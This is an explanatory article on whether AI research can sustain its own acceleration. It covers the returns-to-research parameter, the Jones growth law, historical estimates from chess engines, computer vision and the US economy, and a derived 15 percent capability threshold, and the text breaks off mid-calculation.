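# Returns to AI-assisted research: whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration

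## What the returns parameter measures and why one is the dividing line

In growth economics, the returns to research effort are the percentage by which a technology improves in the long run when research effort rises by one percent. Economists have estimated them for crop yields, computer hardware, medicine and whole national economies. They matter for artificial intelligence because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, such as writing code. Better AI can do more research, which leads to even better AI, so progress might accelerate without further growth in staff or computing power. It might also slow down, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. In the simplest model of this process, progress accelerates if the returns are greater than one and slows if they are less than one.

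*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds a series of such models and puts numbers into one. It concludes that the feedback is not yet strong enough to keep an acceleration going but seems to be getting stronger. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI. METR supported the paper with money and administration, but the figures are its nine authors' own and not an institutional position of METR.

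### The quantities involved

Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the computing power ("compute") needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If a new training method reaches the same level with half the compute, A doubles. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple measure of A based on the training time a model needs to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold on this measure. They add that a fuller measure would also include what models can do beyond predicting text.

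A laboratory uses compute in three ways. Training compute goes into the run that produces the finished model. Experimental compute goes into earlier trial runs, such as a small run to test whether a new architecture learns faster than the old one. Inference compute runs existing models, whether they are answering customers or writing the laboratory's own training software as coding agents.

Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers (which run on inference compute) and experimental compute into one quantity. A laboratory that doubles all three inputs doubles its research effort.

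Capability needs a measure too, and a common one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research organisation Epoch AI compiles it by combining results from many benchmarks, or standardised tests, into a single score for each model. A single benchmark can't distinguish between models once they all get nearly everything right, and combining many benchmarks avoids this problem. On the index, Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Cunningham and colleagues use the index but acknowledge that it has flaws.

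Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay fixed. If one percent more researchers make 0.6 percent more discoveries a year, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.6. Elasticities multiply along a chain. If one percent more rain gives two percent more grass, and one percent more grass gives half a percent more milk, then one percent more rain gives one percent more milk. In the theory of self-accelerating research, whether research can sustain its own acceleration depends on whether the product of the elasticities around the feedback loop is more than one.

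### The Jones law and its two exponents

The equation at the centre of this comes from the economist Charles Jones. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster, permanently. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this, and he proposed a modified model in which long-run growth depends instead on things like the growth of the population. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies his law of motion to software in this form:

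(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

On the left is the growth rate of A, the proportion by which efficiency rises per unit of time. On the right, E is research effort and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. (Cunningham and colleagues write R for research effort and keep E for experimental compute. Here E always means research effort.)

The exponent β measures how past progress affects future progress. When β is positive, a higher A lowers the growth rate because ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.5, doubling efficiency cuts the growth rate that a fixed research staff can achieve to about 71 percent of its previous level. A negative β would mean that each discovery makes the next one easier, as when researchers invent a tool that helps them find further tools.

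The exponent λ describes how the pace of research changes when more people work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If it is less than 1, some of the added effort is wasted because teams unknowingly pursue the same idea or run the same experiment. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), the paper behind Epoch's article, calls this the "stepping on toes" effect. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the pace by about 52 percent.

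The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β. This ratio measures returns because, when effort and efficiency both grow at steady exponential rates, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. At steady rates, the left side of the equation is constant, so on the right side the upward effect of growing effort must exactly cancel the downward effect of growing A. That requires λ times the growth rate of effort to equal β times the growth rate of efficiency, which rearranges to give r. For example, if a field doubles its effort every twelve months and its efficiency doubles every ten, r is 1.2.

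The same number also gives the long-run effect of a one percent rise in effort. Erdil and colleagues solve the equation and find that the increase in A^β over any period is proportional to the sum of E^λ over that period. Once A has grown far beyond its starting value, it is therefore proportional to that sum raised to the power 1/β. If effort is one percent higher throughout, A ends up λ/β percent higher. The definition includes "long-run" because the full effect takes time to appear, while the immediate effect of extra effort depends on λ alone.

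Cunningham and colleagues derive the same quantity from dA/dt, the flow of new improvements, instead of the growth rate, and call it the "return to R&D". They define it as the elasticity of that flow to research effort, divided by one minus the flow's elasticity to A. Multiplying the Jones law by A gives a flow proportional to A^(1−β) · E^λ. The elasticity to effort is λ and the elasticity to A is 1 − β, so the return is λ/(1 − (1 − β)) = λ/β.

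### Where the threshold comes from

In Jones's model, researchers are people. If β is positive, growth in A slows when the number of researchers is fixed, and keeping it steady requires ever more researchers. Growth in A is r times the growth in effort, and effort can grow only as fast as societies supply researchers. For this reason, the size of r long mattered for how fast an economy grows and had little to do with explosive growth.

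AI changes the source of the effort. Epoch considers the extreme case in which AI systems do all the research and the stock of compute on which they run, c, stays fixed. For this purpose A measures how much research work the systems get out of a given amount of computation. Twice the efficiency then means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so effort is simply E = cA. Substituting this into the Jones law gives

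(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Everything on the right except A is constant, so the sign of λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as A rises. If λ is greater than β, r is above one and the growth rate rises with A, so progress accelerates. If λ equals β, r is exactly one, the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially. If λ is less than β, r is below one and the growth rate falls as A rises. Progress continues, but each doubling of A takes longer than the last.

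A small difference in λ can separate these outcomes. Suppose β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6. When A doubles, the larger research force multiplies the pace by 1.52 and the greater difficulty multiplies it by 0.71. Together they make the pace 1.07 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. If λ is 0.4 instead, the larger force multiplies the pace by only 1.32, and each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the one before. The table measures time in units of the first doubling.

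| λ (with β = 0.5) | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 7.5 | A becomes infinite after 14.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 | steady exponential growth |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 13.9 | growth without limit, ever more slowly |

When each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, the times for infinitely many doublings add up to a finite total, so the equation reaches infinite efficiency in a finite time. If the first doubling took six months, that would happen after about seven and a half years.

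Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the same point with a toy model that needs no calculus. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency with which AI researchers run. After two months, the same hardware can therefore run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. The two researchers need three months to write the six papers, and the four who follow need four and a half months to write the eighteen, so progress slows. Suppose instead that the second doubling takes only three papers, and that each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the last. Improvements still get harder to find, but the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1.1, and in the model infinitely many would fit within eight months. The tipping point is where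 each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the one before, because the workforce has also doubled and each doubling takes the same time.

Forethought defines r slightly differently, as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, and its calculations leave out duplication between researchers. This amounts to setting λ at 1, so that r is 1/β. The threshold is still one, but the same r can imply a different speed, because speed in the full equation depends on the difference between the exponents, whereas r is their ratio. For example, a λ of 0.96 with a β of 0.8 gives the same r of 1.2 as in the table, but each doubling then takes about 0.90 times as long as the last.

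### A line between shapes, and where it moves

When r is below one, progress slows over time instead of accelerating, but it can still start out very fast. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and software is doubling every month when AI takes over all the research. Each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

Automation might also bring a sudden jump in the amount of research, apart from any feedback afterwards. If full automation multiplied research effort by 100 overnight in the bottom row of the table, where r is 0.8, the growth rate would rise at once by a factor of 100^0.4, or about 6.3. It would then decline because r is below one, but so slowly that A would have to rise a hundred-million-fold before the growth rate fell back to its level before automation. Real algorithms may well hit some physical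 limit long before that. Still, whether AI progress will be alarmingly fast over a few years depends on the size of the jump as well as on r.

The threshold is exactly one only because of the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to A. If a fixed number of human researchers do so much of the work that one percent more efficiency adds only half a percent to total effort, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ/2−β), and r has to exceed two before progress accelerates. If one percent more efficiency added 1.5 percent to effort, because better algorithms made the AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper to run, r would only have to exceed two thirds. In general, progress accelerates when r times the elasticity of research effort with respect to A exceeds one. This product is the loop strength, the combined effect of one full cycle from better algorithms to better AI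 and back to better algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues need the general form because their A measures efficiency in training. A laboratory that can train the same model with half the compute can train a better model on its old budget, but it does not automatically get twice as many AI researchers. How much more research the better model does has to be estimated separately. The paper therefore splits the second factor in two, so its loop strength is the product of three terms: r, the elasticity of research effort to capability, and the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI similarly warns that its threshold, an r of one, has no special meaning by itself for some of the available data, which concern efficiency in training or in the use of training examples. It adds that the simple case leaves out the compute that experiments need.

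### Four things that often share a name

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for several of these ideas. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill list some of the usages in a note they published with METR. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply the term to any feedback from AI into AI development. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for AI that improves itself with full autonomy, and others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth. Whitfill and Cunningham chose not to use it as a technical term.

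Engineers have designed computer chips on computers for decades, and better chips help them design the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues think that most technologies have some feedback loop of this kind. A loop can be useful even with a strength of 0.1, so the existence of a loop is little evidence that progress can sustain its own acceleration.

Full automation means that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish it from automatability, which AI reaches when it can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. People might continue doing the research for years after that point because of regulation or slow adoption. Full automation also doesn't determine the loop strength. In the bottom row of the table, AI does everything and progress decelerates. Progress could also accelerate while humans still did a large share of the work.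 If r were 3 and one percent more efficiency added half a percent to research effort, the loop strength would be 1.5, which is above the dividing line of one.

When the loop strength is above one, acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that progress speeds up even though human labour, compute and all other outside inputs stay constant. The condition on outside inputs matters in practice because laboratories have been adding staff and chips rapidly, and a speed-up that came from the new chips would not count as self-sustaining.

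Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which is a stronger condition than acceleration. Forethought uses the phrase more loosely, for a period of very rapid and accelerating progress that ends in AI far beyond human ability. In the Jones equation with constant exponents, acceleration always leads to infinity in finite time, because for any fixed r above one the doubling times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. If the exponents can change, growth can accelerate forever without A becoming infinite on any date. This would happen, for instance, if the growth rate of A were equal to the logarithm of A.

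There are good reasons to expect the exponents to change. Forethought points out that software can get only so much out of fixed hardware, and that r has to fall to zero as that limit approaches. Cunningham and colleagues describe a way an acceleration could end sooner. Suppose that training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute for that process to nothing, the total only halves. A doubles once and then stops growing until the other process improves. They call this a growth spurt, and they think spurts are likely because AI will surely be better at some parts of the work than at others. On this view, the infinity results from holding the exponents fixed, and the important question is how far an acceleration would run before the loop strength dropped below one.

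The condition concerns acceleration in algorithmic efficiency, and capability could lag behind efficiency, for example if models were nearing a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that help with AI research from the broad ones that raise economic output. The feedback loop requires only the narrow skills to improve. Progress could therefore accelerate in optimising code, and in other work where answers are easy to check, while most of the economy changed little.

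### Good's inference

The argument that automation leads to an explosion is much older than these models. The British mathematician I. J. Good made it in 1965 in the paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", whose key passage appears in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

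The word "unquestionably" is too strong, because Good's premises can all hold without an explosion. In the earlier case where r is 0.8, AI systems do all the research and each generation designs a better successor, without end. Efficiency eventually passes any level, and in the long run it grows as the tenth power of elapsed time, but every doubling takes seven percent longer than the one before. Good's premises imply that better machines increase research effort and that this effort produces something, so λ is above zero, but they don't determine β. An explosion also requires that the difficulty of the next improvement rise more slowly than the ability to make it, which is the condition that r exceeds one. Cunningham and colleagues object to Good's argument on these grounds, and add that a bottleneck in some other input could also break the inference.

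Good may have meant the weaker claim that machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. That could happen with r below one if the initial jump in effort were large enough and enough room for improvement remained. Whether those conditions hold is also an empirical question that Good's argument doesn't settle.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the idea of recursive self-improvement, later opened a long analysis with Good's paragraph and recast the issue as one of "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment". An investment fund that reinvests all its earnings has a feedback loop and needs no outside money, but whether its growth speeds up depends on how its rate of return changes as the fund gets bigger. For AI research, the evidence on that rate comes from the history of software, and economists' estimates of r fall on both sides of one.

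## Estimates of the return from past research

Estimating r from history requires data on how efficient a technology was at various dates and how much research effort went into improving it. For software, it is often hard to find out how much computation older programs needed, and nobody records research effort directly, so economists use a proxy such as the number of people publishing papers. Erdil and colleagues survey the methods for working with such data and apply them to the US economy, a chess program and four other kinds of software. Their central estimates of r range from about 0.25 to 3.5.

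### Getting r out of the data

The simplest method divides the average growth rate of efficiency by the average growth rate of effort. On a steady path, with both growing exponentially, the result is exactly r. Away from such a path, it can be far off. If a field employs the same hundred researchers for ten years and they keep finding improvements, efficiency rises while effort stays constant, so the ratio is infinite whatever the true r. When effort grows slowly, the ratio is finite but can still be several times too high. The risk of error is greatest when λ is small, because the field then takes a long time to settle onto its steady path.

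With a longer record one can fit the Jones law directly. Taking logarithms turns it into an equation that ordinary linear regression can handle:

log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β · log A + λ · log E

There are three unknowns, so solving for them requires growth rates from at least three periods, or four if the model allows for random variation. A precise estimate requires many more. The regression fails if efficiency stops rising in any period, because zero and negative growth rates have no logarithm. US productivity, for example, fell between 1976 and 1983. Maximum likelihood estimation can handle such periods. The economist adds random variation to the law, then finds the exponents that make the observed history most probable. The result depends on the kind of random variation assumed, and Erdil and colleagues found that seemingly small differences in it changed their estimates of r substantially.

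Even a long record may fail to separate β from λ. If effort and efficiency both grow smoothly, a large λ with a large β fits about as well as a small λ with a small β, provided their ratio is the same. In the US data for 1948 to 2014, the correlation between research effort and productivity is 0.974, so the 67 annual observations are only about as useful as three for telling the exponents apart. This problem affects estimates of the ratio r much less.

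For many kinds of software, the only record is an average growth rate, such as a doubling of efficiency every two years. In these cases, Erdil and colleagues use Bayesian inference, starting from a broad probability distribution over the exponents, called a prior. They then use the growth rate and yearly counts of researchers to update the probability of each combination of exponents. Their prior for r has a median of one and a 90 percent range from 0.027 to 37.5, so it rules out very little, and a single observation narrows it a great deal. However, a single observation can't test the Jones law, because the law has enough free parameters to match any one growth rate.

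### A chess engine

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Developers estimate how much each new version gains in Elo, the rating scale for chess strength, and others have measured how much Elo the engine gains from extra computing time. Erdil and colleagues can therefore express an improvement in the code as the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. In their conversion, doubling the computing time adds about 99 Elo points, so they count a code improvement of that size as a doubling of A. They measure effort by the number of tests run each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers check whether a proposed patch makes the engine stronger. They have 255 observations of efficiency between 2013 and 2024.

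Efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, so the fitted model has to allow for jumps. The best fit has a λ of 0.392 and a β of 0.476, which makes r about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. A 95 percent interval would run from roughly 0.53 to 1.12, so r is probably below one for chess programming but could be slightly above it.

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55 percent a year) by that of testing (23 percent) would have given an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. The fitted exponents may explain the difference. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year. Growth above that rate would fade, but slowly, because λ is so low. Even a small excess would take around eight years to halve, and the record covers only eleven years.

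Stockfish is also the only case where the data give some support to the idea that effort affects progress. A model in which testing has no effect on progress fits significantly worse (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues also fitted models with and without an effect of testing to the first 80 percent of the record and compared how well they predicted the rest. The model with an effect made the remaining observations about 16 times as probable. They still consider the evidence weaker than they would like, and think that extra controls or a different specification could overturn the result.

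One reason for their caution is that causation may run in both directions. Developers might run more tests when the engine is improving quickly and new ideas look promising, which could make testing look more effective than it is. They might also put in more work when progress stalls, which would hide some of the effect. Economists usually deal with this by finding a variable that affects progress only by changing the amount of effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for one and found none they trusted.

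Epoch AI gives the Stockfish estimate more weight than its other software estimates because the data are much better, and calls it weak evidence against runaway acceleration if AI research is like chess programming. It is unclear how similar the two are. A chess engine only has to win games, whereas a language model has to be good at many things. The Fishtest count also measures experiments, so it is closer to a measure of experimental compute than of the number of researchers.

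### Four fields with one growth rate each

The remaining software estimates come from computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming. In computer vision, training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error, halved the amount of experience they needed every eleven months between 2015 and 2019. SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a complicated logical formula true, doubled in efficiency every two years from 1997 to 2018. Linear programming, which finds the best solution to a problem under linear constraints, improved only ninefold over two decades. To measure research effort, Erdil and colleagues counted the people who had published papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications.

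The median estimates of r are 1.44 for computer vision, 1.58 for reinforcement learning, 3.54 for SAT solvers and 1.08 for linear programming. Epoch AI notes that all four exceed one but that the finding is not statistically significant. The 90 percent intervals for three of the fields include one. The interval for SAT solvers, from 1.28 to 6.90, lies entirely above one, but the estimate relies on a rough two-year doubling time. That figure combines the usual rule that hardware doubles every two years with a statement, in the abstract of a study of SAT solvers, that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

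These medians are also close to the simple ratios of the growth rates, which are 1.45, 1.66, 4.17 and 1.51 for the four fields, in the same order. Each median lies between that ratio and one, the median of the prior. This is partly by design, since Erdil and colleagues chose a prior under which steady exponential growth is the typical case. The Bayesian method still improves on the simple ratio because it adds a range and pulls the estimate toward one where the evidence is thin. But the ratio overstated r almost threefold for Stockfish, and nobody can check for a similar error in a field with only one observation.

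The estimates also depend on how one measures efficiency. The nine-month doubling time in computer vision comes from a statistical model that averages progress over many levels of performance. OpenAI instead tracked the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance in image recognition. Forethought reports that this compute fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled every sixteen months. With the same growth in the number of authors, the simple ratio would be about 0.8 instead of 1.45. The periods differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the choice of measure alone could move the ratio for computer vision from above 1 to below 1.

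### The American economy

The estimates for the economy as a whole are much lower. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues collected evidence from industries, products and firms and found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity was falling sharply. As Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* explains, they inferred research productivity from the growth of a technology and the number of people working on it, so an error in the number of researchers changes their apparent productivity.

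For the United States, they estimated an r of about 0.32. Efficiency, measured as total factor productivity (the part of economic output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain), grew by 1.41 percent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 percent a year. They measured effort by dividing investment in intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of college, which they used as an estimate of researchers' wages. Erdil and colleagues fitted their own model to the same data and estimated an r of about 0.25.

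The standard error on that last figure is only 0.056, but it depends on assuming that λ isn't negative, meaning that more researchers wouldn't slow progress down. To see how far chance could have affected the result, Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, then left out the six that gave a negative λ when they calculated the standard error. A separate test, which compares how well the model fits with and without an effect of research effort, can't rule out that the measured effort had no influence on productivity (p = 0.13). The estimate is therefore useful only to someone who already believes, on other grounds, that this kind of research effort drives this kind of growth. Many people reasonably believe that, but the data add little support.

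Output is also hard to measure, because total factor productivity is a residual and depends on how everything else is calculated. One study put its growth in China at 3.6 percent a year between 1978 and 2004. Another, which used a different series for real output, implied growth close to zero. For the same growth in research effort, the estimate of r could therefore be sizable or close to zero, depending on the series. Bloom and colleagues had similar trouble measuring inputs. They wanted to include the falling price of light but gave up because they didn't know how to count all the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had contributed to it.

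### Harder to find, but how much harder?

Ideas are getting harder to find, which means that β is positive, but r can still be well above one, as the history of computer chips shows. Bloom and colleagues, who use chips as a prime example of falling research productivity, report that doubling a chip's density takes more than 18 times as many researchers today as in the early 1970s. That is a little over four doublings of research effort. If density doubled every two years for four decades, it doubled about twenty times, so the simple ratio of density doublings to effort doublings is roughly five. Forethought cites similar earlier estimates by Tom Davidson, one of its researchers. He found an r of around seven for computing hardware over the long run and around five for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, though both may be somewhat too high.

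The same distinction applies to a 2026 post by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who estimate an economic model of AI research and doubt that an intelligence explosion is likely. According to the economics blog Noahpinion's summary of their argument, AI progress has accelerated, but each further unit of progress has required more research spending than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, an explosion is less likely than it would be if every discovery made the next one easier. But ideas also get harder to find (β is positive) in the best fit for Stockfish and in the median estimates for all four of the other software fields, and most of those four still have an r above one. The likelihood of an explosion depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, which is also how Noahpinion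 sums up the wider debate.

Research spending is also an imperfect measure of effort. Erdil and colleagues note that in a field that already receives a lot of money, doubling the spending may not double the real amount of research, because part of the increase goes to higher prices. AI laboratories bid against one another for the same experienced researchers and the same chips. Some of the rising cost of progress could therefore come from higher prices for these inputs, in which case r would be higher than estimates based on spending.

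### Adjusting the estimates for AI

None of these estimates measures what happens when AI does research on AI with a fixed stock of hardware. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's report, try to adjust the available estimates to fit that case. They start mainly from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, because they consider image recognition closer to cutting-edge AI than chess or the other fields. Epoch AI prefers the chess estimate because of the quality of its data. Eth and Davidson also mention preliminary work at Epoch AI that put r for language models at least as high as for computer vision.

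As an outside check, they look at algorithms in general. The median improvement across many kinds of algorithm was 28 percent a year on problems with large datasets. The number of US programmers and of computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year between 1970 and 2014, which would make r about four. They warn that this figure needs "an especially large grain of salt", since the number of programmers is a poor guide to how many people were trying to improve these algorithms.

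Two adjustments raise the estimate. First, the computer vision figure covers only training efficiency, but developers also fine-tune models after training, build scaffolding around them (software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in stages), and make them run faster. These gains multiply with gains in training efficiency, and Eth and Davidson think they could raise r by a factor of up to two. Second, a similar factor might be appropriate for new capabilities, because measuring the compute needed to reach an old level of performance misses much of the value of being able to do something new. With both adjustments, their best guess for r is between one and four.

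Holding hardware constant lowers the estimated return. Compute grew quickly during past software progress, which probably came partly from the extra experiments researchers could run. Growing compute also let them work at scales nobody had tried before, where there may have been easy improvements to find. With fixed hardware, there would be no new scales to explore. Eth and Davidson therefore cut the range to between 0.5 and 2. The lower end applies if progress requires large experiments, and the upper end if methods that need little compute, such as prompting and scaffolding, can produce large gains.

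Davidson separately works through a similar list and puts a number on each step. He starts at 1.4 and doubles it for improved capabilities, a compromise between a factor of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. He adds another 45 percent for improvements after training, which brings the figure to around 4, then lowers it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing. He reduces it to 1.7 to account for the fixed scale of hardware, using the ratio between the nine-month and sixteen-month doubling times in image recognition. Finally, he subtracts 0.5 because he expects returns to diminish more steeply as software approaches its physical limits. That leaves a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. He spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of r, which implies a 58 percent chance that r is above one.

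The upward steps almost triple the starting value, and the downward steps bring it back to slightly below where it began. Davidson based most of them on his own judgement and very little data. Reducing the allowance for capabilities from 2 to 1.6, for example, would by itself bring the median below one. His wide range seems about right for an estimate of this kind, and the median shouldn't carry much weight.

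### Why the historical record may not settle it

Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 survey, has since argued with Parker Whitfill that little more can be learned from this approach. Their new estimates of r again had wide ranges, most of which included values both above and below one. For language models, they first counted papers on natural language processing, as the survey had done for other fields. This gave a central estimate above those for computer vision and reinforcement learning, with a 90 percent interval entirely above one.

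However, a count of papers is only a proxy for the number of researchers, since a laboratory with many researchers may publish very little. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a more direct measure, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They estimated that its spending on compute grew by a factor of about 3.7 a year and its staff by a factor of about 2.3, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. Giving compute two thirds of the weight, which is roughly its share of research spending, and dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of the combined inputs gives an r of about 0.96. Like any simple ratio, this estimate assumes that software progress has been steady, but the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may have accelerated it.

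Both measures leave out research done elsewhere. Many language models use residual connections, which pass information around the layers of a network and were developed for computer vision. OpenAI's researchers also build on academic work that doesn't appear in OpenAI's accounts. Ho and Whitfill think the omission probably makes the estimates too low. Effort has grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so a measure that included both would show slower growth in effort for the same growth in efficiency. The correction might be small if academic ideas often fail at the companies' scale. The right measure is also unclear, since most papers on computer vision have nothing to do with language models.

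*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. Automating research can then offset diminishing returns, because improvements in one sector lead to improvements in others that in turn help the first, and because higher output pays for more research. If the economy works something like this, a single field could have an r below one and still be part of a system that accelerates.

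The measures of efficiency often don't match the theory either. The theory concerns how much research a given amount of computation can do, while the computer vision and reinforcement learning data concern training. More fundamentally, Ho and Whitfill object that most models treat an improvement in AI as equivalent to having more copies of it. Unlimited copies of GPT-2 would be of little use to a research laboratory. A smarter system might be worth far more than additional copies of an existing one, which would raise the effective r. But if intelligence is the output that counts, it may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r.

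They also doubt that the Jones law applies so far outside the range where economists have tested it. It was designed for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, whereas automation could increase research effort by several orders of magnitude in a few years. The law implies that enough researchers could make almost any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Phil Trammell has proposed a variant in which the current level of software limits how much a sudden increase in effort can achieve. This variant is more realistic in this respect but even harder to estimate.

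### Experiments instead of history

Ho and Whitfill conclude that experiments are now the most promising way to learn more. Existing studies compare published models that differ in many ways, whereas an experimenter could change one thing and keep the rest the same. One such experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better training data and how much from better algorithms. If most of it turned out to come from data, they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely.

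Another experiment would give researchers random compute budgets and compare how much they discover. Random budgets couldn't depend on how promising a line of research looked, so the experiment would avoid the problem that Erdil and colleagues couldn't solve for Stockfish. But it would mainly show how progress responds to inputs at the current state of the art. Learning much about β, the rate at which improvements get harder to find, would require continuing the experiment while the algorithms improved considerably.

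They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones. If small runs are a reliable guide, researchers could find improvements without much compute. But checking this at the largest scale requires as much compute as training a leading model, so very few organisations could do it. Existing records could also provide some evidence, for example on whether software advances come mostly from laboratories with a lot of compute or from the same few researchers.

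Until someone runs such experiments, choosing r for a model of AI progress is largely a matter of judgement. Cunningham and colleagues set r to one in their 2026 calibration, a value within most of the ranges in the table. Averaging the rows would make little sense because they measure different kinds of efficiency and effort.

| Domain | Data | r | Interval or standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | 255 observations of efficiency; tests per day, 2013–2024 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
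| Computer vision | one growth rate for training efficiency, 2012–2022; authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
| Reinforcement learning | one growth rate for use of experience, 2015–2019; authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) |
| SAT solvers | one approximate growth rate, 1997–2018; authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) |
| Linear programming | one growth rate, 1998–2018; authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) |
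| US economy, original estimate | productivity; research spending divided by wages | 0.32 | – |
| US economy, refitted | same data, 1948–2014 | 0.25 | standard error 0.056, if λ is above zero |
| Algorithms in general | median improvement across algorithms; US programmers and graduates | about 4 | – |
| Language models | growth of OpenAI's staff and compute spending, 2022–2025; training efficiency | about 0.96 | – |
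| AI software, hardware growing | computer vision and other estimates, adjusted by judgement | – | 1–4 (best guess) |
| AI software, hardware fixed | same, with a reduction for fixed hardware | – | 0.5–2 (best guess) |
| AI software, Davidson's own figure | computer vision estimate with five adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 (full range) |

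## How the 15 percent threshold is derived

An r of one puts AI progress on the dividing line only if research effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, which it may not. Cunningham and colleagues put numbers on r and on the link from algorithms to capability. They then calculate that, for progress to speed itself up, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research effort by 15 percent.

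### From two loops to three terms

The baseline model has two feedback loops. In the first, which Jones's model already includes, efficiency directly affects further improvements. In the second, which is the core loop, greater efficiency raises capability, and greater capability leads to new improvements. Training compute stays fixed, so capability can rise only through better algorithms.

In the notation of the Jones law, the flow of improvements, dA/dt, is proportional to A^(1−β) · E^λ. Let k be the elasticity of capability to efficiency, and m the elasticity of research effort to capability. Now suppose that A rises by one percent. The direct effect changes the flow by 1 − β percent. Through the core loop, capability rises by k percent, so effort rises by m · k percent and the flow by λ · m · k percent. The growth rate of A is the flow divided by A, so it increases only if the flow rises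 by more than the one percent by which A rose:

(1 − β) + λ · m · k > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides leaves λ · m · k > β, and dividing by β gives

r · m · k > 1

This is the three-term condition. It assumes that β is positive. If β were negative, the direct loop would accelerate progress without help from AI.

The condition is easier to test in this form because it contains only the ratio of λ to β, which can be estimated more precisely from historical data than either exponent alone. Cunningham and colleagues think estimating the product and tracking whether it approaches one is arguably the most important empirical task in the field.

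### Filling in the numbers

On a steady path, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For efficiency, the paper uses a tripling every year, the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024).

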